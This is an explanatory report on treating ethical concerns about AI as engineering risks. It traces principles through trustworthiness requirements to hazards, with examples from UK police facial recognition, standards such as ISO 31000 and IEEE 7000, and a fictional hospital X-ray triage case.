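# From Ethical Principles to Trustworthiness Requirements to Hazards: Managing Ethical Concerns in AI as Risks

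## Principles, requirements, hazards and risk: the basic ideas

Managing ethical concerns as risks is an approach to AI governance. An organisation starts with general moral principles, such as preventing harm or respecting people's autonomy, and works out the requirements its AI system must meet to honour them. It then searches the parts of the system for hazards, which are places where the system could fail to meet those requirements. As a factory would with an unguarded machine, it estimates how bad the consequences of each hazard could be, decides whether they are acceptable, fixes what isn't, and keeps checking. In this report, "the chain" means the sequence from principle to requirement to hazard to treatment.

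For example, police in the United Kingdom who have a picture of an unknown suspect, say from a doorbell camera, can search it against about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The ethical complaint is that the system is unfair to Black and Asian people and to women.

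*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reports how often facial recognition software returned false candidates for different demographic groups. The laboratory's scientists ran 3,914 searches with the faces of people who were not in the test database, so every candidate the software returned was a mistake. The software counts two faces as a possible match only if their similarity reaches a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, there were no false candidates for anybody. At 0.8, false candidates came up in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects overall and 9.9% for Black women.

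So "the system discriminates" becomes "at a threshold of 0.8, a search on a Black person's face is over a hundred times as likely to produce a false candidate as a search on a White person's". This suggests raising the threshold, but that is only a partial repair. At 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches where that person was in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold, and the success rate still differed by group: 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for White and 87% for Black.

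### Five principles

Fairness is one entry on a fairly short list of moral demands that people make of AI. By the late 2010s so many organisations had published such lists that the lists themselves needed sorting out. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, took six prominent ones, from sources as different as the Partnership on AI and a House of Lords committee, and counted 47 principles. Four headings from medical ethics covered most of the ground, and they added a fifth:

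- Beneficence: AI should do good, for people and for the planet.
- Non-maleficence: AI should do no harm, which in the six documents mostly means protecting privacy, keeping systems secure and preventing misuse.
- Autonomy: people should keep the power to decide, including the power to decide what to delegate to a machine and to take it back.
- Justice: AI should spread its benefits widely and should not discriminate.
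- Explicability: somebody should be able to understand how the system works, and somebody should answer for the way it works.

The added principle is explicability, and Floridi and Cowls argue that the other four depend on it. People need some understanding of what a system is doing to tell whether it does good or harm. They also need to know how it would make a decision before they can sensibly delegate that decision, and why a bad outcome happened before they can assign blame. Floridi and Cowls also warn that the six documents often use one word for different things ("justice" covers anything from non-discrimination to social insurance), and that all of them came from global initiatives or western liberal democracies.

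### The EU expert group's guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, went further than listing principles. It presented its guidelines in April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It took existing law for granted and wrote about the other two properties, moving from abstract principles to requirements and then to a concrete list of questions.

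The group calls the four principles "ethical imperatives" because practitioners should always strive to follow them. Pratesi and Straccia summarise them in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. Respect for human autonomy rules out systems that coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and calls for human oversight. Prevention of harm covers dignity and mental integrity as well as bodily safety, with extra care for vulnerable people. Fairness means distributing benefits and burdens justly, without bias or stigma, and using means that are proportionate to their ends. Explicability means being open about what a system can do and what it is for, and explaining its decisions as far as possible, since people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

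The expert group's list does not include beneficence as a separate principle, though it appears below as a requirement. Otherwise, the list closely matches Floridi and Cowls's. Floridi sat on the expert group, and he and Cowls say it largely adopted their five-principle framework, so the agreement between the two lists is weak evidence that either is right.

The group's seven requirements are properties that an AI system, or the organisation running it, must have to honour the principles:

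- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody can supervise the system and step in.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate and reliable, withstands attack and has a fallback for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: the operator protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls who can get at it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and the operator can trace and explain its decisions.
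- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias and open to people with disabilities, and those it affects have a say in it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits people, future generations included, and its makers consider its effects on society and on other living things.
- Accountability: somebody is responsible for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can get redress.

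The expert group's list of seven requirements is fairly representative, although not every framework uses seven. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) uses six and treats safety, sustainability and data governance as commitments that underpin all of them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines, the largest of which covered 200 documents. Of the seven most frequent principles, only "responsibility" had no counterpart among the expert group's requirements. However, this shows agreement only on the names of the principles, which is easier to reach than agreement on what they require.

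The last layer is the assessment list. Organisations tried out a draft in the second half of 2019, and in July 2020 the group published the final version, known as ALTAI, a checklist that developers and users of AI can use to examine their own systems. A checklist reminds developers to ask about bias, but it doesn't settle how much a given amount of bias matters or whether to deal with it before a privacy problem. Papademas and colleagues complain that guidelines of this kind offer no way to quantify trustworthiness. The proposal to manage ethical concerns as risks is largely to borrow the methods that safety engineers have long used to rank problems.

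### Harm, hazard and failure mode

Harm is damage to people, their rights, society or the environment. Engineers working on safety-related systems have mostly used the word for damage to people's health and physical integrity, so including rights and society broadens its meaning. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A failure mode is a specific way a component can fail to do what its users require of it. A component is any part or processing step that somebody can examine on its own, such as the training data, the model, a sensor or the operator's screen.

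In the police example, the harm is that officers question or arrest an innocent person. The hazard is a candidate list that includes innocent people, more of them from some groups than from others. There are several possible failure modes. The laboratory's figures suggest the threshold, while the vendor, Cognitec, points to the age of the software. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police database runs version 5.5, while the current version is 5.9, and a Cognitec manager told the outlet that upgrades since 5.5 have significantly reduced bias. Police inspectors also found problems with how the software was used. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists blurred photographs, photographs with several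 faces, and investigators who relied too heavily on a match.

A hazard can exist for years without any known harm. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, cite internal documents showing that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from facial recognition searches, although nobody knows how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The APCC, the association of police and crime commissioners, also knew of no individual cases of harm and attributed this to "luck" rather than "design". Engineers distinguish hazard from harm because they want to act on the hazard before harm occurs.

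### Two definitions of risk

Risk has two standard definitions, which Steimers and Schneider compare in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), a study from Germany's institute for occupational safety. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for safety standards on machinery and medical devices, covers only bad outcomes and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

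The definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. In September 2024 UK police chiefs learned that the face search was biased, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about losing leads. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey describe, the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

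Suppose the organisation is the police and the objective is to identify suspects. Under ISO 31000, the higher threshold then increased the risk, because officers could rely less on a search to produce a lead. Bias still counts, but as a threat to police objectives, perhaps through lawsuits or lost trust. Under Guide 51, if the people in the database are those who might be harmed, the same change reduced the risk, because fewer innocent people appeared on a candidate list. The lost leads are considered only later, when somebody weighs the remaining risk against the benefits.

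The two definitions differ a little less than that contrast suggests. A police force can include equal treatment in its objectives (UK public bodies have a legal duty to consider equality), and applying ISO 31000 then gives a result much closer to Guide 51's. Someone using Guide 51 could also count the harm to the next victim of an offender whom the search missed. Under either definition, somebody has to choose whose objectives or whose harm to count before calculating the risk.

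The fall from 56% to 14% does not make the choice easier, because the figure includes both correct and false matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about eight correct matches in a hundred. But the test used mostly good photographs of volunteers, which are very different from security camera stills, and the police have not disclosed the threshold they use.

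### The risk management cycle

The procedure is much the same under both definitions. The names of the steps vary between standards, but the usual order is context, identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment and monitoring.

Setting the context means establishing what the system is for, whom it affects and how much risk is acceptable. An organisation's risk appetite is the amount of risk it has decided to accept. Safety engineers prefer the term tolerable risk, which is the level people accept in a given setting and state of the art. Steimers and Schneider attribute that level largely to a tacit social consensus, which shifts with the size of the possible damage, the benefits, the costs and whether people took on the risk voluntarily. Their example is nuclear power in Germany, where accidents turned the public against it and politicians soon followed. In 2022 they saw few settled attitudes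 towards AI. On this account, less risk should be tolerable for people whose custody photographs are in a police database, because they did not volunteer.

Identification is the search for hazards under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an officer uploading a blurred photograph. A common tool is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list the ways each part can fail, then score and rank them. AI makes this step harder because people tend to use it in settings too complex for anyone to define their boundaries completely.

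In the analysis step, analysts estimate how severe the harm from each hazard would be and how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how exposed people are, how often the hazardous event happens and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the face search, these factors are the number of searches, the rate of false candidates and the chance that a trained operator, or later the investigating officer, notices the mistake. In the evaluation step, analysts compare the estimate with the limit from the context step. Organisations often bring in an outside party for this step to get a neutral opinion.

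If the risk is too high, it has to be treated. In Guide 51's order of preference, designing the hazard out comes first, then putting a safeguard around it, then informing the user. The British response included some of each. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups, kept the two rounds of human review, and had the police reissue their training and guidance. Bot Mutiny reports that nearly a year later, inspectors still found investigators who did not know that a match is only intelligence and calls for further enquiries. This is roughly why informing the user comes last. The risk that remains after treatment is the residual risk, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. The same person should check that the treatment has not created a new risk, such as a higher threshold hiding a correct match.

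Monitoring means watching the system in use and starting the process again when the facts change. It only helps if someone acts on the results. Home Office tests in 2022 showed more false positives for women, but the facial recognition search stayed in use. On 4 November 2026, the government announced an independent watchdog for police technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

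### The main positions

People who share this vocabulary disagree about how much of ethics it covers. Proponents of the chain from principles to hazards hold that an organisation can treat an ethical concern like any other hazard, by finding it in a component, scoring it and reducing it. EU legislators also regulate by risk in the AI Act, but they name health, safety and fundamental rights as the things to protect and set the limits in law. Some safety engineers prefer to start with unacceptable losses and look for anything in the whole system, including people, that could cause them. Others want developers to argue, with evidence, that a particular system is ethically acceptable in its setting. Sceptics reply that some ethical wrongs are not risks. They argue that police who use software to single out faces by race have already wronged the people it singles out, even if no officer acts on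 the results.

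## The case for treating ethical concerns as hazards

The fullest argument for the chain comes from Vyhmeister, Gonzalez-Castane and Östberg (2022), who work on AI in factories. *Risk as a driver for AI framework development on manufacturing* argues that ethics guidelines still leave a wide gap between principles and anything a developer can act on, and that a company can call its AI ethical while knowing little about the risks it creates. Manufacturers have had standards for machinery, workers' safety and environmental impact since the 1990s, and the three researchers want to extend those practices to AI ethics.

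Vyhmeister and González-Castañé write on *Trustworthy AI*, the resulting project's web page, that ethical considerations "must be handled as hazards". Elsewhere the group writes "can and should", which is easier to defend because "must" suggests that no other method would work.

### The argument step by step

The argument of Vyhmeister and colleagues has four premises:

1. People can trust an AI system only if it acts reliably, which means with a low risk of bad outcomes.
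2. Each trustworthiness requirement exists to lower the risk of some bad outcome.
3. A system that does not meet a requirement is therefore a source of risk, or in engineers' terms a hazard.
4. Industry already has tested methods for finding, ranking and controlling hazards.

The conclusion is that companies should use those methods on ethical concerns too.

*AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* reports that governments, regulators and increasingly companies treat risk management as the cornerstone of trust in AI. They expect the public to gain confidence once somebody understands the risks, takes responsibility for them and works to prevent them. But reliability is only part of trust. *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* divides trust into competence, communication and shared values, and reports that it breaks down more often over clashing values and poor communication than over technical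 faults. Workers may distrust a system that times their breaks all the more because it never makes an error. This weakens the case for treating ethical concerns as hazards only to a limited extent, because the group wants companies to manage values as well as technical faults, and because preventing harm is worthwhile even if nobody trusts the system more afterwards.

The case depends most on the premise that each requirement exists to lower the risk of a bad outcome. Without it, there is no reason to call an unmet requirement a hazard. The premise is plausible for robustness, and for most of privacy and human oversight, but less so for transparency. Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant, correctly by the company's own criteria, and the company refuses to explain why. One reason to demand an explanation is that explanations expose mistakes, which is a reason about outcomes.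 Many people would add that the company owes the applicant an explanation even if there was no mistake. If they are right, an estimate of risk leaves out part of what is wrong with the refusal, and sceptics rely on examples like this.

An unmet requirement may not create a hazard in a particular system, even if meeting that requirement lowers risk in general. Software that suggests canteen menus, for example, has little need of a fallback plan. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet, as when a company has to collect data on its workers' ethnicity to find out whether a system is biased. An unmet requirement is therefore better treated as a reason to look for a hazard and estimate its size.

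The group's process starts with a screening based on the EU's AI Act. The screening includes eight questions about fundamental rights, such as whether the system violates human dignity, freedom or equality. If the system fails, the company has to change it substantially or give it up, however unlikely the harm is. This answers the worry that a company could excuse a violation of human dignity by calling it unlikely. But the group also concedes a good deal to the sceptics, since risk management then covers only the ethical demands that remain after the screening.

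The remaining premise is that the methods are tested, but engineers tested them mostly on equipment, where they can count breakdowns and see what caused them. A good record with machine guards is weak evidence that the same methods work for fairness. The methods do have a practical advantage, because manufacturers already use them. An ethical concern in the risk register comes up at a meeting people already have to attend and competes for an existing budget. This is why the group designed its framework to supplement a company's existing risk management rather than replace it. Valoggia, of the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, sees a similar advantage in engineering for privacy and ethics, where risk gives people from different disciplines a common purpose and is likely to make them work less in isolation.

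### What counts as an ethical risk

Vyhmeister and colleagues define an ethical risk, or e-risk, as the probability of an event combined with its impact on the AI system's ethical objectives. These objectives include the trustworthiness requirements, any other values the company wants the system to respect, and social, legal and environmental constraints. Measuring risk against objectives comes from the standard definition in ISO 31000, and combining probability with the size of the damage is close to the one in Guide 51.

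Counting requirements and values among the objectives has two advantages. An ethical failure then matters in its own right, as bias does for a police force with equal treatment as an objective, and nobody has to prove an injury first. A factory with no policy for deleting old camera footage of its workers already falls short on data governance, even if nobody has misused the footage.

The footage example also shows a weakness in the definition. The policy is already missing, so the probability of that shortfall is 1, and the risk estimate depends entirely on how bad somebody thinks the shortfall is. An analyst could instead estimate the probability that someone will misuse the footage, but that again requires predicting an injury.

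In later work, the group uses "e-risk" to mean the conditions and processes that can disrupt a system's expected behaviour because somebody neglected a requirement. By Guide 51's definitions, that is much closer to a hazard than to a risk. This matters in practice because a company can list such conditions but can't rank them without some estimate of their size.

The group has a procedure for handling conflicts between objectives. The company first checks that none of the values it wants to add contradicts fundamental rights or the law. If the values conflict with one another, the company ranks them, for instance with the analytic hierarchy process, in which decision-makers compare options two at a time and use their answers to calculate a weight for each. It can then drop values that have little effect on the system or that conflict strongly with higher-ranked ones.

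For each value that remains, the company chooses a measure and scores the current state on a scale from 0 (the worst case) to 1 (the best). Suppose the value is that workers should understand the machines around them, and the measure is the share of workers who can explain why a robot stopped. If the worst case is 50%, the best is 100% and the current figure is 80%, the score is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6. If a new display raises the share to 90%, the score rises to 0.8, and the company can compare that gain with any loss on another value, such as privacy.

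The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on who sets the weights. A concern that matters a lot to the night shift could be dropped because managers gave it a low weight. Recording the weights at least gives the night shift something specific to dispute.

### What the chain adds to a list of principles

Suppose a factory uses a camera to stop a robot arm whenever a worker comes close, and the pictures that the developers used for training include hardly anyone in a headscarf. A list of principles would tell the factory to prevent harm and be fair. If its engineers followed the chain, they would also have an entry in a risk register, perhaps like this:

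- Moral reason: preventing harm, and fairness, because the camera is more likely to miss women who wear headscarves.
- Requirements: technical robustness and safety; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
- Hazard: training pictures that don't represent the workforce.
- Priority: high, because the arm can cause serious injury and people work near it on every shift.
- Control: a pressure mat that stops the arm, until the developers have retrained the model on better pictures.
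- Owner: the engineer responsible for the training data.
- Metric: the share of approaches that the camera misses, with and without headscarves.
- Review: when the factory moves the camera, changes the work clothes or updates the model.

Naming an owner addresses a problem the group sees in many companies, where the legal department doesn't understand the technology well enough to apply the law to it and the developers don't know what the law or ethics may require. The group's framework therefore includes a "risk architecture", which sets out who is responsible for what and who reports to whom. A register also lets engineers reuse what they have learned. If another plant buys a similar camera, its staff can check for the same gap in the training pictures before anyone gets hurt.

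To set priorities, a company considers how likely the event is, what its consequences would be and how much risk it has decided to accept. The group later developed a scoring method for this as part of a fuller framework, TAI-PRM. The group also specifies when to review the risks, in more detail than most ethics guidelines do. At a minimum, the company must repeat the process when it adds a part to the system, changes how parts connect in a way that affects other parts, changes the data, adds a function, alters an interface or puts the system to a new use, or when a new regulation changes the system's risk level.

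The link from each control to its moral reason is most useful when somebody wants to remove the control. A production manager who is annoyed that the mat keeps stopping the arm can look up why it is there and whom it protects. This makes people less likely to remove a safeguard because nobody remembers what it was for. It won't stop them from removing one deliberately. The British police chiefs who reversed the higher threshold for face searches knew that its purpose was to reduce bias.

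### Earlier standards and a rival definition

The idea of an ethical hazard is older than the group's work. In 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. According to *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025), the standard defines ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", and ethical risk as the probability of such harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to a hazard. The standard applies the vocabulary of machine safety to harms that a safety engineer would not normally look for, such as distress or a loss of social cohesion.

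BS 8611 broadens the meaning of harm, whereas Vyhmeister and colleagues broaden the objectives, so the two approaches can disagree. If a company secretly reads its workers' private messages and nobody ever finds out, it has failed on privacy, and the group's definition applies immediately. Under BS 8611, somebody would have to argue that the reading is likely to damage well-being. Standard 7000 from the engineering association IEEE, which covers ethical concerns in system design, is closer to the group's approach. It defines ethical risk as a risk to ethical values and uses ISO 31000's definition of risk.

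Douglas and colleagues think BS 8611 puts too much emphasis on harm. Their example is a reckless driver who hits nobody, and so may do wrong without doing harm. They define an ethical risk as any risk associated with an AI system that may cause people involved with it to fail in their ethical responsibilities towards others. To find such risks, they ask who makes decisions about the system, who is exposed to the risk and who benefits. In the factory, managers choose the camera and benefit from faster production, while the workers near the arm are exposed to the risk and may have had no say. Adding these roles to the register entry above would be useful, because the entry lists a set of pictures as the hazard and omits the people who accepted them. It would also make the concern harder to assign to a component, because the fault may lie in the relationship between managers and workers, which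 better pictures would not repair.

### The OECD and NIST frameworks

International bodies have adopted much of the same reasoning for AI in general. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* combines ISO 31000, the American framework described below and the OECD's own guidance on responsible business into four steps. An organisation defines the scope, including which AI principles are relevant, then assesses the risks, treats them and governs the whole process. It assesses "risks to trustworthy AI", so trustworthiness itself is the objective, much as it is for Vyhmeister and colleagues. The OECD also wants organisations to look at individual, aggregate and societal levels, because small risks can add up in ways that are easy to miss when assessing a system component by component. A hiring tool with a slight bias may look tolerable at one company but do serious damage if most employers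 in a city use it.

The American framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies at every stage, while the other three can apply to a particular system. NIST's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, which includes safety, privacy, transparency, accountability and fairness, overlaps heavily with the EU expert group's requirements. The list omits human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment, although NIST counts damage to society and the planet among the risks of AI.

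NIST has since added guidance for particular uses. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the whole framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which seems to be largely a new label for AI. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026), has a picture of "different areas of AI", such as health, energy and cars. The diagram for the new draft still has the same four functions.

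According to NIST, the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. If risk is measured against objectives, whoever sets the objectives also decides which ethical failures count as risks. A company that took its objectives from a framework revised in this way could stop recording a data centre's carbon emissions as an ethical risk even if the emissions stayed the same. The emissions would still count under BS 8611, because its definition of harm includes damage to environmental well-being.

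## From ethical principles to trustworthiness requirements

A company can't check whether its software is just until someone has decided what justice requires of that software. Requirements left out at this stage are rarely added later. For example, if nobody writes down that the system should benefit people, later steps won't flag a system that benefits no one.

Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) made one of the more complete attempts at this translation in *From What to How*. They reviewed 425 sources on how to develop ethical AI, and needed categories more concrete than five principles to sort the available tools. So they grouped the detailed requirements from the EU expert group's guidelines under the principles, with a few changes.

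| Principle | Detailed requirements | Closest items among the expert group's seven |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Stakeholder participation; protection of fundamental rights; sustainability; justification of the system's purpose | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; human agency and oversight; societal and environmental well-being; no close match for justification |
| Non-maleficence | Security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility; privacy and data protection; data quality; social impact | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; societal and environmental well-being |
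| Autonomy | Human agency; human oversight | Human agency and oversight |
| Justice | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility; effects on society and democracy; auditability; reporting of negative impacts; open handling of trade-offs; redress | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
| Explicability | Traceability; explainability; interpretability | Transparency |

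Beneficence becomes a duty to consult the people affected, respect their rights, check how much energy and material the system uses, and link its purpose to a clear benefit. The demand for a clear purpose was added because nobody should build an AI system for its own sake. These requirements don't measure how much good the system does, so a developer could meet all four with a system that helps hardly anyone. Almost all the tools Morley and colleagues found for beneficence were for the planning stages, so they wouldn't reveal this.

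The expert group's four principles leave out beneficence. Developers who start from them ask whether a system coerces people, harms them, treats them unfairly or hides how it works, so a harmless but pointless system passes. Adding beneficence back doesn't fully solve this. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) lists beneficence as one of four basic principles, but its six overall requirements don't include showing that the system benefits anyone.

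Non-maleficence translates mostly into engineering requirements. The data quality requirement is useful because it directs developers to a cause of harm (errors and social biases in the data) before anyone is hurt. The requirements in this row deal less well with systems that do harm by working as intended. Only "social impact", which covers physical and mental well-being, would address an accurate, secure and reliable system designed to make a gambling app harder to stop using.

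Autonomy has only two requirements, that users can make informed decisions about the system and that humans oversee it. The oversight requirement adds a supervisor, though autonomy is mainly about people running their own lives. The requirement on informed decisions covers only users, so it leaves out many of the people with most at stake, such as job applicants when a recruiter uses a hiring tool.

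Most people would expect to find bias and accessibility in the justice row. Most of the other items are procedural, and the expert group puts those under accountability. Floridi and Cowls treat accountability as part of explicability, so Floridi has contributed to two different placements. The row drops the demand that AI should spread its benefits widely, so a company could satisfy every item with a diagnostic tool that only rich hospitals can afford.

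The principle of explicability becomes a requirement to document the data and the decision process, and to be able to explain both the technology and the human decisions around it. This leaves out the expert group's demand that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A company can meet a requirement to explain without honouring the principle. Morley and colleagues imagine a lender that refuses a mortgage because of the applicant's gender, then explains that a much higher income might have changed the outcome.

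Morley and colleagues accept that a different set of principles and requirements would also have worked, and warn developers against treating the mapping as a checklist.

### One requirement can serve several principles

The table lists each detailed requirement only once, which makes the links look simpler than they are. Even here, the expert group's single requirement of societal and environmental well-being is spread across three rows.

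Privacy is the clearest case. The table lists it under non-maleficence, presumably because leaked data can hurt people. But Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a common conception of privacy as control over what information people share, with whom and for what purposes, which makes it at least as much about autonomy. Consent is also classified inconsistently. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) includes informed consent under privacy in a worked example, while *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) puts a person's consent to having their vital signs monitored under autonomy.

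It is safer to record every principle that a requirement serves, because a fix may satisfy only some of them. A hospital that encrypts its patients' scans protects the scans from a leak, but it doesn't give patients any say in who uses them. If the hospital's risk register links privacy only to harm prevention, encryption will look sufficient.

### How to justify a translation

Moral philosophers call this kind of translation "specification". It narrows a general norm by adding who should do what, when and by what means, until the norm can guide a particular decision. Van de Poel turned the idea into a tool for engineers, the values hierarchy, which has three levels. Values describe what is good in general, norms describe what honouring a value means in a particular setting, and design requirements describe what engineers or managers have to deliver.

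Aizenberg and van den Hoven use the value of privacy as an example. In some settings, stakeholders may take it to mean three norms: informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Consent then becomes an opt-in requirement, so that the system processes nobody's data without explicit permission. Confidentiality becomes a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

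People can argue about each of these steps separately, but they can't get from "respect privacy" to an opt-in box by logic alone. In another setting, such as when a patient is unconscious, the norm of consent may be no use at all. Working back from a requirement to the value, people ask why somebody included it. The requirement may be a means to the value, a goal that contributes to it, a condition that makes it achievable without contributing directly, or a way to remove an obstacle. These distinctions help when somebody wants to drop a requirement. A hospital can replace one method of encryption with a better one, but removing an access log undermines other safeguards. The log doesn't protect privacy by itself, but an auditor needs it to find out who opened a file.

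Moving down from a value to a requirement means asking whether meeting the requirement would count as honouring the value in this setting. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) records these "counts as" links in formal logic, which allows automatic checks of how far a system meets its stated values. The paper acknowledges that experts have to redo the interpretation for every application, possibly with different results, and that the method only covers measurable requirements.

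A translation can also stop too early. The AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* uses the example of fairness at an insurance company that sets prices with AI. One resulting requirement is that the system should not "unfairly target vulnerable consumers" to get the most they are willing to pay. This doesn't define "unfairly", so the company and a consumer group could agree on the requirement but disagree about which prices violate it. Another requirement, a mechanism for flagging discrimination quickly, is much easier to check.

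Often the disagreement starts higher up, with what the value means. Van de Poel illustrates this with a health app and three conceptions of privacy:

- If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously and delete it after a while.
- If privacy is control, the app needs a screen where users choose what to share and can change their minds, and a database that keeps track of their choices.
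- If privacy means that information stays where it is appropriate (with the doctor, say, but not the employer), somebody has to establish those norms first and build them into the way data flows.

An app could satisfy one of these conceptions and fail the other two. In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) think people often overlook that the result depends on how designers conceive of a value. If a developer writes only "privacy" in the register, readers can't tell which conception the developer chose.

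Design for values, the wider method that includes the hierarchy, is largely about who gets to make these choices. Designers identify the users and the people whom the technology affects indirectly, ask what matters to them, draft the hierarchy, build a prototype, and revise the hierarchy when the prototype reveals something new. They don't simply adopt whatever stakeholders want. Van de Poel points out that discrimination isn't a moral value just because some people find it important to treat others differently based on race. Somebody has to give reasons for each value, ideally in a discussion that includes more people than the designers and their client.

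Talking to people can also reveal what a list of requirements tends to miss. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe a robot that lifts patients out of bed. A safe angle and speed are easy to specify. But when a nurse does the lifting, the nurse and patient also build a relationship, and patients who trust their carers are more honest about symptoms and more likely to take their medication. A robot could therefore meet every lifting requirement and still make care worse.

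### A constructed example: prioritising chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital plans to buy a model that sorts chest X-rays, so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. The hospital, the model and all the numbers here are fictional. Its staff take each principle to one norm and one testable requirement:

| Principle | Norm in this hospital | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Patients with urgent conditions get help sooner | In a three-month trial, the median wait for a report on an urgent X-ray falls by at least 30% |
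| Non-maleficence | The model doesn't send urgent cases down the queue | Of the X-rays that two radiologists independently call urgent, the model marks no more than 5% as routine |
| Autonomy | Radiologists stay in charge of the queue | A radiologist can move any X-ray to the front in one step, and the model can't move it back |
| Justice | The model works equally well for all groups of patients | The share of urgent X-rays that the model marks as routine differs by no more than 2 percentage points between women and men, and between ethnic groups |
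| Explicability | Radiologists can tell why an X-ray is near the front | In a test, at least nine in ten radiologists can tell from the screen which finding moved an X-ray up |

None of the numbers follows from its principle. Whether 5% is acceptable depends partly on the wait for a routine X-ray. A mistake may do little damage if the wait is two hours, but the limit should probably be much lower if it is two weeks.

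The justice requirement is also hard to test because it takes a lot of data. If the true rate is about 5% in both groups, the hospital needs roughly 900 urgent X-rays from each group to measure the difference to within 2 percentage points. Collecting that many from a small ethnic group could take years. The hospital could pool its data with other hospitals or accept a less certain answer, but it should decide which before the trial.

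The autonomy requirement protects radiologists but not patients, who might want to know that software ranked their scan. One requirement per principle is enough for an illustration, but a real hospital would need several for each. It would then have to search for hazards, meaning anything in the data, the model or the screen that could make it miss a target.

### IEEE 7000: from stakeholders' values to requirements

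The hospital staff in the example started from a list of principles. IEEE 7000, the standard on ethical concerns in system design, starts from the people around the system instead. ISO (2022) published it as an international standard in November 2022. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the procedure, and they are hardly neutral, since both belonged to the group that wrote it. In outline, it has six steps:

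1. Describe the system and its setting. The organisation works out where and how people will use it, brings in a wide group of stakeholders and sets aside enough time and money. A "value lead", who knows both ethics and some engineering, guides the work but isn't solely in charge of ethics.
2. Collect values. The team and the stakeholders answer three questions. Which values would the system help or harm if people used it widely? What would it do to the character of those affected in the long run? Which of the team's own moral priorities does it affect that they would want society to keep? The questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, and the team can add a fourth from the local culture.
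3. Group the values. A core value, such as privacy, matters for its own sake. Under it come value qualities, such as informed consent, which are the particular ways a system can honour or undermine it. The team then fills gaps from the law and the philosophical literature.
4. Rank the core values. Managers and stakeholder representatives use seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the organisation's leaders can take responsibility for the ranking.
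5. Write an ethical value requirement for each pair of core value and quality. For privacy and informed consent, it could be that users can consent easily, on the basis of information that they can get at instantly and that a layperson understands. Where possible, the team adds a threshold to test.
6. Ask what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement, and choose controls. A "value register" records the whole line from value to control.

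By its last step, IEEE 7000 has reached much the same result as the chain from principles to hazards. Some requirements can be met by changing the organisation, so they never go to the engineers. For instance, if a shop's app has a button for calling staff, the shop has to employ enough staff to answer.

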